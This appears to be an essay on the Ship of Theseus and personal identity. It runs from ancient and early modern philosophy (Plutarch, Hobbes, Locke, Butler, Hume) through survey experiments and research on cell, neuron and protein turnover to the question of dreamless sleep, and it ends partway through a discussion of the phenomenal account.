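# The Ship of Theseus and Personal Identity: Ageing, Sleep, Concussion and Memory Loss

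## The ship, the puzzle, and the accounts of a person to be tested

The Ship of Theseus is a puzzle about identity over time. The keepers of a wooden ship replace its planks one by one until none of the original timber remains. Is it still the ship they started with? Philosophers have argued about this for more than two thousand years, usually with people in mind as well as ships. A human body replaces much of its matter over a lifetime. Consciousness stops in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and injury or disease can erase memories or change a person's character. Each of these raises the question of whether the human being at the end is the one who was there at the start. Theories of personal identity give rival answers.

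The story comes from Plutarch's *Theseus*, a life of the legendary Athenian hero. The Athenians kept the thirty-oared galley on which Theseus had sailed home, replacing its old timbers with sound ones, and they still had it in the time of Demetrius Phalereus, who governed the city from 317 to 307 BC. Philosophers made the ship a stock example in what Bernadotte Perrin translated in 1914 as "the mooted question of growth". Some held that it remained the same ship and others that it did not, and Plutarch does not take a side.

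In the Greek text, which Sententiae Antiquae's *Rowing the Same Ship, Twice* prints beside a translation, that "question of growth" is the *auxomenos logos*, or Growing Argument. The argument was about people, so the ship came into philosophy as an illustration of a problem about human beings. Bowin (2002), in *Chrysippus' Puzzle About Identity*, traces it to Epicharmus, a comic playwright of the fifth century BC. A debtor asks his creditor whether a number of pebbles is still the same number if someone adds one, and whether a measure of length is still the same measure if someone cuts a piece off. The creditor says no both times. The debtor replies that people, too, are always changing, some growing and others declining. He concludes that the man who took out the loan is gone and that he himself owes nothing. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Constitution*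 retells, the creditor hits him and then explains that he can't be held responsible either. The joke depends on the assumption that a person is nothing more than a certain collection of matter. Philosophers in Plato's Academy probably revived the argument in the third century BC, in Bowin's view to show that the notion of personal identity leads to absurdity.

Thomas Hobbes, in *Elements of Philosophy* (1655), added a second ship to the puzzle. Suppose someone had kept the old planks as they were removed and later put them back together in the same order. Hobbes thought the result would "without doubt" be the original ship. But if the repaired ship is also the original, then two ships are numerically one, "which is absurd". He meant this as an objection to the idea that form alone makes a thing the same over time. He also rejected matter alone as a general answer, because the matter in a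 human body is always changing, so the man who is punished would never be the same man who sinned.

Hobbes proposed that the answer depends on the name under which we ask, such as "body", "man" or "ship". An old man is not the same body as the infant he was, since the two differ in size, yet he may be the same man, because his actions and thoughts all proceed from one "beginning of motion" that dates from when he came into being. Hobbes took a ship to be matter in a certain shape, so a ship with no original plank left is a different ship, and a half-repaired one is partly the same and partly not. On this view, a sailor can survive a complete change of matter but a ship cannot. Anyone who argues from the ship to the sailor therefore has to explain why the two cases should be treated alike.

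### Four claims that cannot all be true

Things are qualitatively similar when they have similar properties, as two new coins from the same mint do, and numerically identical when they are one and the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) gives the example of a pan that is cold at one time and hot at another but is still the same pan. To persist is to exist at more than one time as numerically the same thing, and a thing can persist through a great deal of qualitative change. The puzzle is entirely about numerical identity, since both of Hobbes's later ships clearly look like the first.

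Adriaenssen and Alma (2021), in *Thomas Hobbes and Thomas White on Identity and Discontinuous Existence*, call the ships Original, Replacement (the ship under continual repair) and Reassembly (the ship built from the old planks). The puzzle comes from four claims, each of which looks hard to deny.

1. Gradual repair preserves a ship, so Original = Replacement.
2. The same parts in the same order make the same ship, so Original = Reassembly.
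3. There are two ships at the end, so Replacement ≠ Reassembly.
4. Identity is transitive: if A = B and B = C, then A = C.

Identity is also symmetrical, so claim 1 implies that Replacement = Original. Together with claims 2 and 4, this implies that Replacement = Reassembly, which contradicts claim 3. Any three of the four claims are consistent, so every solution involves rejecting one of them or finding an ambiguity in the names.

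Transitivity is the hardest to abandon, because it follows from Leibniz's Law, the principle that if *a* is identical with *b* then whatever is true of *a* is true of *b*. Suppose *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*. Then *b* has the property of being identical with *c*, and since *a* is *b*, *a* has that property too. The philosopher Peter Geach avoided the problem by denying that there is a relation of plain identity. On his view one can only ask whether *a* is the same ship as *b*, or the same body, or the same something else. Replacement could then be the same ship as Original while Reassembly is the same body as Original, and since these are different relations, it doesn't follow that Replacement and Reassembly are the same thing. Some commentators have read Hobbes in this way, but Adriaenssen and Alma find no evidence that he treated the two ships like that.

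Four-dimensionalists think the puzzle arises from the names. They hold that things extend through time and have temporal parts, just as they extend through space and have spatial parts. David Lewis and Theodore Sider are the view's best-known recent defenders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the comparison of a state route whose last stretch also counts as a city highway, so that two distinct roads share a segment. Similarly, there could have been two ships all along, which shared every temporal part until the carpenters began work. The name "Original" never referred to exactly one of them, and claims 1 and 2 are both true only if its reference changes from one claim to the other. The drawback is that someone who counted one ship in the harbour on the first day was in a sense looking at two.

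Those who reject both remedies have to choose between claims 1 and 2. Hobbes gave up claim 1 in 1655. In the 1970s, the philosopher Brian Smart thought the repaired ship was obviously the original and saw no real puzzle, while David Wiggins called the case "irreclaimably paradoxical".

### What people say when asked

Experiments can test whether ordinary people find the case puzzling. Rose, Machery and colleagues, in *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* (2020), gave 2,722 people in 22 countries a story about a rowboat. John built the boat, Drifter, thirty years ago and has since replaced every plank, keeping the old ones in his shed. Last month he assembled the old planks exactly to his original plans, so he now has two rowboats. He has promised to lend Drifter to his friends Suzy and Andy, who disagree about which boat that is. Suzy thinks it is the one John has maintained, and Andy thinks it is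 the one with the original planks. Participants had to side with Suzy or Andy, then rate their certainty from 0 to 100.

The researchers excluded 296 people who failed a comprehension question. Of the remaining 2,426, 64% sided with Suzy, but the share varied a lot by place. In Italy 82% chose the maintained boat. A sample in Mongolia split evenly, and among the Nasa, an indigenous people of Colombia, 71% chose the boat made from the old planks. So did 63% of Bedouin participants in Israel, though with only 38 of them the result could be due to chance. Average certainty was about 79 on both sides. People who scored highest on a test of reflective thinking were more divided than those who scored lowest, with 58% choosing the maintained boat compared with 76%. Rose and colleagues concluded that people everywhere are drawn to two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and that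 the case is a genuine puzzle, though one that people can solve to their own satisfaction.

Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues argue in *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) that the conclusion does not follow from the data. In their view, the sign of a puzzle is that one person feels inclined to assert two incompatible things. The rowboat study showed disagreement between people, most of whom felt no detectable conflict. They compare this to the dispute over who writes novels as Elena Ferrante. Some readers suspect the historian Marcella Marmo, and others the writer Domenico Starnone. Marmo is not Starnone, but nobody thinks that this dispute threatens the transitivity of identity. Campdelacreu and colleagues also thought that the story skipped the steps that make the problem compelling. A teacher would first get students to agree that a wall survives the gradual replacement of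 its bricks, then that a watch survives being taken apart for cleaning, and only then introduce the ship.

This objection is a good one, and five later online experiments addressed it by letting participants answer that both boats had a claim to be the original, or that neither did. Each experiment had between 97 and 135 British and American participants. "Both" was the most common answer every time, at between 44% and 71%, and "neither" never got above 7%. Some of the "both" answers may not reflect conflict, since two of the experiments asked only whether "there is a sense" in which each boat is Drifter, and a person can agree to that for both boats without feeling torn. But "both" was still the most common answer when participants were asked what they felt inclined to say, though in one of those versions its lead over the maintained boat was small enough to be chance. When participants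 then had to choose one boat, the majority favoured different boats in different versions. These results are fairly direct evidence of conflict within individual readers, at least English-speaking ones, and they show no sign that either principle regularly prevails.

The intuition that the repaired ship is the same ship would be a weak foundation for a theory of what people are, because there is a rival intuition of about equal strength.

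### Persisting, and being the same sort of person

Applying the puzzle to people adds a further confusion, because the phrase "the same person" has two uses. When a woman loses much of her memory after an illness, or becomes coarse and impulsive after an accident, her family may say that she is not the same person any more. They usually mean that she has changed, not that she has ceased to exist and someone else has replaced her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* points out that the remark presupposes that she existed before and still exists. It concerns the properties that define her as the individual she is, such as her values and attachments, and philosophers call this the characterization question. The persistence question is whether she still exists.

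Both questions matter, and a patient's family may well care more about the first. But they can have different answers, and evidence that someone's character has changed is not necessarily evidence that the person has ceased to exist. Much of the difficulty with brain injury and dementia is deciding which question a finding helps to answer.

Philosophers often phrase the persistence question as asking under what conditions a person at one time is the same person as a person at another time. On the most common definition, which goes back to John Locke, a person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself. A human body in an irreversible vegetative state has no mental life, so it is not a person in that sense, and asking only about persons at both times leaves out the possibility that the patient is still there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore prefers a wider question: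 given someone who is a person now, what does it take for anything at another time, person or not, to be her? That version leaves open whether any of us was once an embryo.

Persistence is also different from the evidence for it. Matching fingerprints can convince a court that the man in the dock is the burglar, but they are not what makes him the same man, since he could lose his fingers and still be that man. The main accounts disagree about whether memory and bodily resemblance are also only evidence, or whether one of them might be what makes someone the same person.

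### The accounts

On the psychological account, a person persists through psychological continuity, roughly an overlapping chain of memories, intentions, beliefs and other mental links. Its defenders usually add that the chain must have the right sort of cause and must not branch into two people. Derek Parfit is the most influential modern defender of the account, which developed from Locke's. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay* in 1694, Locke held that as long as the same consciousness continues, a change in someone's substance no more makes them two persons than a change of clothes makes a man two men.

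Animalism is the view that each of us is a human organism and persists as long as that organism lives. Eric Olson is a leading defender. On this view, we can persist without any mental continuity, so a patient who has permanently lost consciousness but is biologically alive still exists. Locke held a similar view of the identity of a *man*, which *Of Identity and Diversity* places in one continued life, carried on by "constantly fleeting particles of matter". But he thought the man and the person were distinct, and that either could continue without the other. Animalists think there is only one thing, the animal, which is a person for part of its life.

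Jeff McMahan's embodied mind account falls somewhere between these. On this view, a person persists as long as enough of the same brain can still support consciousness. A person can survive the loss of their memories and character, but ceases to exist when the capacity for consciousness is permanently lost, even if the heart and lungs still work.

On the phenomenal account, whose main defender is Barry Dainton, a person persists through continuity of experience, or of the capacity for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably groups Dainton with the psychological-continuity theorists, but his account differs greatly from theirs in cases of memory loss, because a stream of experience could in principle continue unbroken while every memory in it disappeared.

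Soul or further-fact views hold that identity consists in something beyond all bodily and mental continuities. Richard Swinburne, for example, holds that a human being has an immaterial soul as well as a body, and that the person goes where the soul goes. According to the overview *Personal Identity*, nearly all theorists today reject separately existing entities such as souls. A philosopher who rejects them can still accept a further fact by holding that facts about identity do not reduce to any others. These views are hard to test against cases, since no amount of change in body or mind entails that the further fact no longer holds.

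Four-dimensionalism treats a person, like a ship, as a whole extended in time, with a childhood and an old age as parts. By itself, it does not specify which stages belong to the same person. Lewis joined them by psychological relations, and someone else could join them by the life of an organism, so four-dimensionalism is better understood as a complement to the other accounts than as an alternative.

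*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. Of the 1,615 who answered the question on personal identity, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* lists 43.65% as accepting or leaning towards the psychological view, 19.07% the biological view and 14.86% the further-fact view, with 31.58% under "other". The figures add up to more than 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer; counting only those who endorsed a single view, the psychological share falls to 39.44%. The embodied mind and phenomenal accounts had no option of their own, and it is unclear which answers their supporters chose.

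The psychological camp seems to be divided. The PhilPapers survey also included a question about a teletransporter, a machine that destroys a traveller and makes a perfect copy elsewhere from new matter. Only 35.24% thought the traveller survives, while 40.06% thought the traveller dies, even though the copy has all the traveller's memories and intentions. So quite a few philosophers who favour psychological continuity probably think it must run through the same brain, or at least have a more ordinary cause than a machine.

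### Replacement, interruption and loss

Three different things happen in the ship story. Carpenters replace old planks with new ones. The ship that someone reassembles from the old planks was, for a time, only a pile of timber. And each time a carpenter removes a plank, the ship lacks that part until a new one is fitted. People undergo all three kinds of change, often separately, and these changes raise different problems for different accounts of personal identity.

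Plutarch described replacement, in which new material takes over the function of the old and the ship can keep sailing throughout. Ordinary bodily turnover is like this, and so is a hip replacement, which one participant in the later boat experiments gave as a reason for thinking that Drifter survives. Replacement is mainly a problem for anyone who believes, like the debtor in the comedy, that a person is a particular portion of matter. The second ship also has a human counterpart, but only in imagined cases where someone collects a body's cast-off matter and reassembles it.

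Interruption raises the separate question of whether a thing can stop existing and then exist again. Hobbes argued about this with his friend Thomas White, whose dialogues *De mundo* appeared in 1642. White held that nothing ever comes back once it has ceased to exist, because an effect depends on its entire causal history, which never repeats. Hobbes replied in a manuscript that a ship ceases to be a ship when someone takes it apart, but that the same ship exists again if someone puts the same planks back together with the same nails. Yet in the same manuscript he held that a ship that loses its rudder, and so cannot sail, has ceased to exist, and that fitting a new rudder produces a different ship of the same kind. Adriaenssen and Alma think he was wavering between two standards, one that requires an unbroken history and one that does not.

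In dreamless sleep or under anaesthesia, the brain stays in one piece and keeps its capacities, so the person is more like a ship at anchor than a dismantled one. Experience stops, however, and how much that matters depends on the account of personal identity. For an animalist, the relevant process is life, which continues throughout. Someone who identifies a person with a stream of experience has to explain how the same person can exist before and after a gap in that stream.

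The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus also gave an ancient example of loss without replacement. He imagined a man, Dion, and gave the name Theon to all of Dion except one foot. Surgeons then amputate that foot. Dion and Theon would now occupy exactly the same matter, which Chrysippus thought impossible for two individuals, so he concluded that one of them must have perished and said it was Theon. Bowin, following the historian David Sedley, explains that the man grieving for his foot has to be Dion, since Theon never had that foot. On this reading, Chrysippus was answering the Growing Argument, which implies that any subtraction destroys the man. His answer fits common sense, since people do survive amputations.

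A foot is an easy case, however. Profound amnesia removes memories, some brain injuries remove restraint or concern for others, and dementia can remove most of what a family would mention when describing the patient. The usual reason for thinking that the repaired ship survives is that its form and function continue while the timber changes. That reasoning does not help here, because these patients lose form while much of their matter remains.

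## A body rebuilt over decades

Ordinary ageing is the closest human counterpart to the Ship of Theseus. How close depends on how much of the body changes, which popular accounts tend to exaggerate.

### How much of the body is new

An adult has about 30 trillion cells. *Cell Replacement by the Numbers* (2021), from the Weizmann Institute of Science, describes how the biologists Ron Sender and Ron Milo used the lifespans of the most common types of cell to work out how many are replaced each day. About 330 billion cells die every day and roughly as many form. Some 90% of these are blood cells.

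At that rate the body makes as many cells as it contains in 80 to 100 days, which Fischetti, in *Our Bodies Replace Billions of Cells Every Day*, calls "the equivalent of a new you". But not every cell is replaced in that time, because the total counts some kinds of cell many times and others hardly at all. Red blood cells live for about 120 days and make up 65% of the daily turnover, according to *The “telomereless” erythrocytes and telomere‐length dependent erythropoiesis*, which draws on Sender and Milo's data. These figures imply that the body has about 26 trillion red cells, and that roughly a third of them, nearly nine trillion, remain after 80 days. In the same period the lining of the gut, whose cells typically live less than a week, replaces itself more than ten times, and each replacement adds to the total.

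Counting cells also treats a muscle cell as equal to a red blood cell, which is far smaller. By weight, the body produces a little under 100 grams of new cells a day and needs about a year and a half to make a body's worth. Most of this new material is blood and gut cells. Fat cells last 12 years on average and muscle cells 50, and Fischetti puts fat and muscle together at 72% of the total mass of our cells.

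The old claim that the body renews itself every seven years has a similar fault, since it gives a single figure for tissues that renew at very different rates. Olaf Bergmann, a cell biologist at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, corrected it in Live Science's *Does the human body replace itself every 7 years?* Most of the skin and gut is probably new within months, and most liver cells within three years. But the heart replaces only about 40% of its muscle cells in a lifetime. Karolinska Institutet (2009) put the rate at 1% a year in a 20-year-old, falling to 0.5% at 75. Some neurons last for life, so the body never replaces all its original cells.

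### Dating cells with bomb carbon

Researchers can estimate when a cell formed by comparing the carbon-14 in its DNA with the record of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. Above-ground nuclear tests between 1955 and 1963 sharply raised the atmospheric level of this rare radioactive form of carbon. The level fell steadily after the Test Ban Treaty of 1963, mainly because the oceans and living things absorbed the excess. Plants take in carbon dioxide from the air, and people eat plants or animals that have eaten plants, so the carbon entering the body closely follows the carbon in the air. When a cell divides, it copies its DNA using the carbon available at the time. The DNA exchanges very little carbon afterwards, so its carbon-14 level reflects the atmospheric level around the time the cell formed.

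Suppose a woman was born in 1940 and her neurons contain only the low level of carbon-14 found before the nuclear tests. Those neurons must have formed before 1955. If she had kept making many new ones, their average carbon-14 level would be higher.

*Retrospective birth dating of cells in humans* (2005) applied the method to the occipital cortex, at the back of the brain, and found that the neurons there were as old as the person, although other cells had been replaced. *The Age of Human Cerebral Cortex Neurons* (2006) extended the result to the major areas of the cortex. It also used tissue from patients who had received BrdU, a chemical that dividing cells build into their DNA, and again detected no new neurons. Ernst and Frisén (2015), in *Adult Neurogenesis in Humans*, point out that cortical neurons are as old as the person even after a stroke.

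Microglia, the brain's resident immune cells, are much younger than the neurons around them. Réu, Khosravi and colleagues (2017), in *The Lifespan and Turnover of Microglia in the Human Brain*, found that about 28% of microglia are renewed each year and that their average age is 4.2 years, though a few are more than twenty years old. So a small piece of cortex contains neurons that formed around the time of birth alongside immune cells that mostly formed in the last few years.

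The lens of the eye is another exception to turnover, because the proteins in its core last for life. These transparent proteins form almost entirely around birth, and the body never clears them away because the lens core has no blood vessels and a capsule surrounds the whole lens. Lynnerup, Kjeldsen and colleagues (2008), in *Radiocarbon Dating of the Human Eye Lens Crystallines Reveal Proteins*, measured radiocarbon in the lens cores of 13 dead people and estimated the birth years of most of them to within about a year and a half.

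### New neurons in the hippocampus

Researchers have long disputed whether adults make any new neurons. The dispute centres on the hippocampus, a region essential for memory. Spalding, Bergmann and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of hippocampal neurogenesis in adult humans*, found too much bomb carbon there for all the neurons to be original. They estimated that about a third of hippocampal neurons belong to a population that renews itself, gaining some 700 cells a day and replacing 1.75% of its cells each year. Critics replied that cells can add carbon to their DNA without dividing, through chemical changes such as methylation. Réu and colleagues consider that effect too small for the method to detect.

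The carbon evidence did not identify the progenitor cells, which would divide to produce new neurons. Ionut Dumitru, Marta Paterlini and colleagues reported them in *Identification of proliferating neural progenitors in the adult human hippocampus* (2025). They measured gene activity in individual cell nuclei from six children aged five or younger, and trained a machine-learning algorithm to recognise the progenitor cells. They then searched adult tissue for the same pattern of gene activity and found it in people aged 20 to 78. According to Karolinska Institutet's *New research confirms that neurons form in the adult brain* (2025), some adults had many of these cells and others hardly any.

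The Transmitter's *Machine learning spots neural progenitors in adult human brains* quotes other neuroscientists' doubts. Juan Arellano of Yale University noted that the team needed an algorithm to find the cells and found none in 5 of the 14 adults. He also wondered whether they were neural progenitors, because their gene activity partly overlaps with that of other cell types. Shawn Sorrells of the University of Pittsburgh objected that many donors had serious psychiatric conditions or neurological injuries, which can affect cell division. Evgenia Salta, who accepts that the cells exist, said they might have originated before birth and matured later.

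A second group has since identified stem cells and immature neurons in adult hippocampi (*Human hippocampal neurogenesis in adulthood, ageing and Alzheimer's disease*, 2026). Several researchers interviewed in Hurt's *Can you grow new brain cells?* (2026) now regard the existence of adult neurogenesis as more or less settled. They think the open questions are how much there is and what it does. Sorrells remains sceptical because nobody has seen one cell turn into the next.

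Who is right matters little for the question of identity. If a third of the neurons in the hippocampus turn over at 1.75% a year, that is about 0.6% of all its neurons, and the cortex is unaffected. This turnover also differs from the ship's repair, in which a carpenter cuts each new plank to fit the gap left by the old one. By "turnover" Spalding and colleagues mean an exchange across the whole population of cells, and they do not suggest that a new neuron takes over the function of one that died.

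### Below the cell

Even a neuron that lasts ninety years has its matter replaced, because cells constantly break down their proteins and build new ones. *Precisely measured protein lifetimes in the mouse brain reveal differences across tissues* (Fornasiero, Mandad and colleagues, 2018) reports how fast this happens in mice. The researchers fed mice lysine, a building block of protein, made with a heavier form of carbon, and measured how much of it had entered each brain protein after 5, 14 and 21 days. In the cortex, protein lifetimes ranged from about a day to several hundred days, and most were between 3 and 13 days.

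"Lifetime" here means half-life, the time it takes for half the molecules of a protein to disappear. If a protein has half-life *h* and each molecule is equally likely to break down on any day, the fraction of the original molecules left after time *t* is (1/2)^(*t*/*h*). With a half-life of 10 days, a year contains 36.5 half-lives, so about one original molecule in 97 billion is left. A protein with a half-life of 100 days still has about 8% of its original molecules after a year and takes ten years to fall to one in 97 billion.

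Atoms can stay in the body longer than the molecules they belong to, as if the Athenians had repaired the ship with sound wood cut from some of its rotten planks. Fornasiero and colleagues estimated that only about half the lysine in new brain protein comes directly from food, and that the rest comes from proteins the body has broken down.

Some proteins last much longer. For *Do Perineuronal Nets Stabilize the Engram of a Synaptic Circuit?* (2024), Lev-Ram, Lemieux and colleagues raised mice whose proteins contained heavy nitrogen, then switched them to normal food. Eighteen months later, 8% of one DNA-packaging protein was still heavy, as was 4% of a protein from myelin, the insulation around nerve fibres. The figures for components of the perineuronal net, a mesh that surrounds some neurons, ranged from 2% to 7%. Synapses, where neurons communicate, sit in holes in this mesh, but their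 own proteins had turned over quickly. *Systematic analysis of protein turnover in primary cells* (Mathieson, Franken and colleagues, 2018) reports that an earlier team found 40–50% of certain proteins in the pores of the cell nucleus still present in rat brains after six months.

Lev-Ram and colleagues speculate that the pattern of holes in the net preserves very old memories while the synaptic proteins are replaced. When they gave mice a drug that blocks the enzymes that erode the net, the mice learned to fear a signal normally but remembered it poorly four weeks later. This suggests that reshaping the net helps a memory last, but is far from showing that the net stores the memory. The net's own material is also gradually replaced.

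These brain measurements come from mice and rats, which live for only a few years, and human rates could be quite different. Human neurons are unlikely to keep most of their proteins for decades, but nobody has measured how much remains in a living person. The best evidence for permanent parts of the human body is for the DNA of neurons and the core of the eye's lens.

### From new matter to a new person

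Take a woman of sixty and a photograph of her at ten. The argument that they are two different people goes as follows.

1. The woman's body contains almost none of the matter that was in the girl's body.
2. A thing at one time is numerically identical with a thing at another time only if both consist of the same matter.
3. A person is nothing more than her body.
4. Therefore the woman is not the girl in the photograph.

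The biology supports the first premise, with a few exceptions such as the DNA in her cortical neurons. The argument depends mainly on the premise about sameness of matter, which is ambiguous. If "the same matter" means *all* the same matter, a haircut is enough to produce a new person and the fifty years are irrelevant. The debtor in the Greek comedy takes this position.

If the premise means *most* of the same matter, it conflicts with the transitivity of identity. Suppose, for simplicity, that the woman replaces a tenth of her matter each year. At eleven she has most of the matter she had at ten, so she is the same person. The same holds for each year up to sixty. By transitivity, the woman is the girl. But she has very little of the girl's matter, so by the same rule she isn't the girl. The obvious repair is to require only an unbroken chain of stages, each sharing most of its matter with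 the next. A gradually renewed body meets that requirement, so the woman is the girl after all.

So only the extreme version of the premise is consistent and yields the conclusion. Some philosophers have accepted that version, at least for ordinary objects.

### Locke's oak and Butler's reply

Locke wrote in *Of Identity and Diversity* that if someone adds or removes a single atom from a lump of matter, "it is no longer the same mass". But he denied that this rule covers living things. An oak that grows from a sapling into a great tree and then loses its branches is still the same oak, and a colt that becomes a horse is the same horse whether it is fat or lean. Each stays the same because its parts are organised to take in and distribute nourishment, so that new particles come to share in one continuing life.

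Locke compared an animal to a watch, whose parts are also organised for a purpose. He thought a watch that could continually repair and enlarge itself by exchanging tiny parts, while its parts shared one life, would be very like an animal's body, except that an animal's motion comes from within, whereas somebody has to wind a watch. His answer to the argument is therefore that the woman and the girl are one human being but not one mass of matter. The photograph shows the same human being, and the protein measurements concern the mass.

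Joseph Butler, an English bishop and philosopher, thought this was playing with the word "same". In his 1736 dissertation on personal identity, he imagined a man who swears that the same tree has stood in one place for fifty years. The man means that it is the same tree for the purposes of property and everyday life. Butler argued that if the tree has kept none of its original particles, it is the same only "in a loose and popular sense", because in the strict and philosophical sense a thing cannot be the same as something with which it has nothing in common.

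Butler accepted the premise about matter but not the conclusion that people are forever being replaced. He held that persons are identical in the strict sense, and therefore that a person can't be a body whose matter comes and goes. In *The Analogy of Religion*, to which he attached the dissertation, he also used bodily turnover to support life after death. He reasoned that if we have already lost much of our bodies and are still here, losing the rest at death need not destroy us.

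The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived Butler's distinction in the late 1960s. He held that what we call one ship is a succession of different objects, each with its own exact set of parts, which we treat as one thing because it suits us. A court could settle by convention which ship belongs to whom, but no convention can settle whether a patient will be the one who feels the pain of tomorrow's operation. Chisholm therefore thought that persons persist in the strict sense. He later took seriously the idea that a person might be some tiny physical thing inside the brain.

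The point about pain is a good reason to think that personal identity is not a matter of convenience, but it gives no reason to think that identity requires unchanging matter. Whether an animal is still alive tomorrow is not up to a court either, and the animal will have replaced some of its matter by then. Butler's step from strict identity to an unchanging substance relies on the premise that Locke had denied. The turnover figures can't settle that disagreement, but they are relevant to Chisholm's tiny thing, which would have to remain in place from birth to death. Atoms in a neuron's DNA might remain that long, but there is no evidence that any one of them is what thinks.

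### Hume and the identity we invent

David Hume, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), agreed that strict identity excludes change but did not exempt persons. He tried to explain why we still believe that changing things stay the same. One reason is that we judge a change by its size relative to the whole. Adding a mountain to a planet does not make us call it a different planet, although a change of a few inches might be enough with a small object. Another reason is that when change is gradual, the mind moves from each stage to the next without noticing a break. When a ship has had many repairs, the common purpose of its parts also influences us. In plants and animals, the parts also depend on one another as causes and effects. Hume's example was again an oak, which we call the same even if it has not kept a single particle.

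Hume then applied this explanation to the mind. In his bundle view of the self, the mind is made up of "successive perceptions only", and we have no idea of anything in which they take place. We still suppose that we have an "invariable and uninterrupted existence" throughout our lives, but Hume called the identity we ascribe to the mind fictitious, and of the same kind as the identity we ascribe to plants and animals.

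Hume's account of the psychology is plausible, and it fits the pull that many people felt towards the maintained rowboat. But calling the identity a fiction depends on his definition. Terence Penelhum objected in 1955 that a succession of different notes can be a single tune, and that it is no mistake to say so. In the same way, a body can have different matter at different times and still be one body, because numerical identity doesn't require a thing to stay exactly as it was, as the example of the heated pan shows. Hume would need a separate argument that a change of matter threatens identity more than a change of temperature does, and the fact that we overlook gradual changes is not such an argument.

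### Organisms and artefacts

Hume treated the difference between ships and animals as one of degree. Two more recent philosophers, David Wiggins and Peter van Inwagen, think it is a difference in kind, which would give Locke's answer a firmer basis.

Wiggins argues in *Sameness and Substance* (1980) that an organism belongs to a natural kind with its own characteristic way of developing and functioning. Biologists can discover how an oak or a human being develops and functions, and from this we can tell which changes it can survive. An artefact has only a function that people have given it, and there may be no comparable facts to discover about how much repair a ship can survive.

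Van Inwagen goes further in *Material Beings* (1990), arguing that several things make up one larger thing only when their activity constitutes a life. On his view, planks never make up a ship. There are only particles arranged in the shape of one, so the ancient puzzle is about an object that does not exist. He holds that a human being does exist, and persists as long as its life continues, even as its particles are replaced.

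Most people will find it harder to believe that there are no ships than that ships are puzzling. But we can distinguish organisms from artefacts without denying that ships exist, and the biology gives the distinction some support. A body breaks down its own proteins, makes new ones and puts them in place, while a ship needs carpenters to replace its parts. The animalist can therefore say that a body is one life rather than a series of lives because each stage of the process produces the next. This also explains why the intuition about the ship is weaker. Outsiders do all the work, so the only things in the ship itself that connect the old stage to the new one are its form and whatever timber is left.

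The distinction is not perfectly sharp. A surgeon who fits an artificial hip replaces a part from outside, as a carpenter replaces a plank, and Locke's self-repairing watch would be an artefact with something like a metabolism. These cases blur the boundary, but they don't show that ordinary ageing is close to it.

### Neurons as the planks that stay

A common response is that the puzzle doesn't arise for people, because the neurons of the cortex, which support thought and memory, are not replaced. The rest of the body changes, but on this view the part that matters is original.

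The facts are right for whole cells. But a sixty-year-old's neuron is the same cell she had at ten only in the way that the oak is the same oak. If mouse brains are any guide, most of the neuron's proteins have been replaced many times. Anyone who counts it as one persisting neuron already accepts that a living thing can survive the replacement of most of its matter. They then have no obvious reason to deny this of the whole body, so the response is no longer needed.

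Someone who ties identity to original matter could point to the matter that stays, chiefly the DNA, though this is an odd basis for identity. A neuron needs its DNA to survive, but what a person remembers depends largely on how neurons connect with each other, and the proteins at those connections are among the parts that are replaced quickly. If keeping some original material were enough, the core of the eye's lens would serve equally well, yet people don't think that removing the lens in cataract surgery threatens the patient's identity.

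Permanent neurons still matter to the embodied mind account, which requires enough of the same brain to go on supporting consciousness. On this account a person clearly survives ageing, because the cortex keeps both its cells and its function. But this does not show that survival requires keeping the same cells. To test that, one would have to consider a brain whose neurons were all replaced, quickly or slowly, which does not happen in any human life.

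Ageing does count against the view that a person is a particular portion of matter. Someone can keep that view only by accepting that a person ceases to exist whenever the body loses any matter, or by following Butler and Chisholm in making the person something other than the changing body. The further-fact view therefore remains possible, but the replacement of matter gives no independent reason to believe it. Four-dimensionalists can say that the girl and the woman are different temporal parts of one person, made of different matter. The animalist, psychological and embodied mind accounts all allow the woman to be the girl, and a change of matter as such is no problem for the phenomenal account. Ageing can't decide between these accounts, because in a healthy life the organism, the brain and the chains of memory all continue together.

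## A night of dreamless sleep

In ordinary ageing, a person's matter changes while the activities of body and mind carry on. During eight hours of sleep, by contrast, a body makes only about 30 grams of new cells at the rate given above, so a person wakes up made of almost the same matter as the night before. But for part of the night, the sleeper seems to have no experiences. Anyone who thinks that people are essentially conscious beings has to explain what happens to the sleeper during that time.

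Locke thought that someone remains the same person after a night of dreamless sleep. He compared a change of substance to a change of clothes, and added that there might be "a long or a short sleep between". If a man is conscious of yesterday's actions as his own, then he is the person who did them. But this rule has a strange result if Socrates thinks while he is asleep and the waking Socrates is never conscious of those thoughts. Locke held that Socrates asleep and Socrates awake would then be two persons, and that punishing one for the other's thoughts would be as unjust as punishing a man for what his twin did.

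On Hume's bundle view, by contrast, the mind is only a succession of perceptions, so nothing is left of it when they stop. Hume accepted this and wrote that in sound sleep he "may truly be said not to exist".

Even if Hume was right that a person doesn't exist during dreamless sleep, the same person might exist again in the morning, just as the same cricket match resumes after stopping for lunch. Hobbes allowed this kind of interrupted existence for a dismantled ship, but Thomas White ruled it out. Dreamless sleep is therefore fatal only if both Hume and White were right.

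### The case for the phenomenal account

Sleep is a serious problem for the phenomenal account, which ties a person's persistence to experience. *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence* (Dainton and Bayne, 2005) begins with a puzzle from Bernard Williams, told as two stories. In the first, a machine swaps all the memories and character traits of two people, and it is natural to say that they have exchanged bodies. In the second, a captor tells you he will torture you tomorrow, but will first replace your memories and character with someone else's. Most people would still be afraid, although the same thing happens to their body and mind as in the first story.

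Dainton and Bayne think the puzzle disappears once we separate psychological continuity from phenomenal continuity, which joins one moment of experience to the next. People who hear the first story probably imagine the stream of experience moving with the memories, while those who hear the second imagine it staying where it is. Both expect the person to go where the stream goes. Dainton and Bayne also imagine someone who permanently loses all capacity for experience but goes on walking and talking as before. They suspect that many people would regard this much as they regard death.

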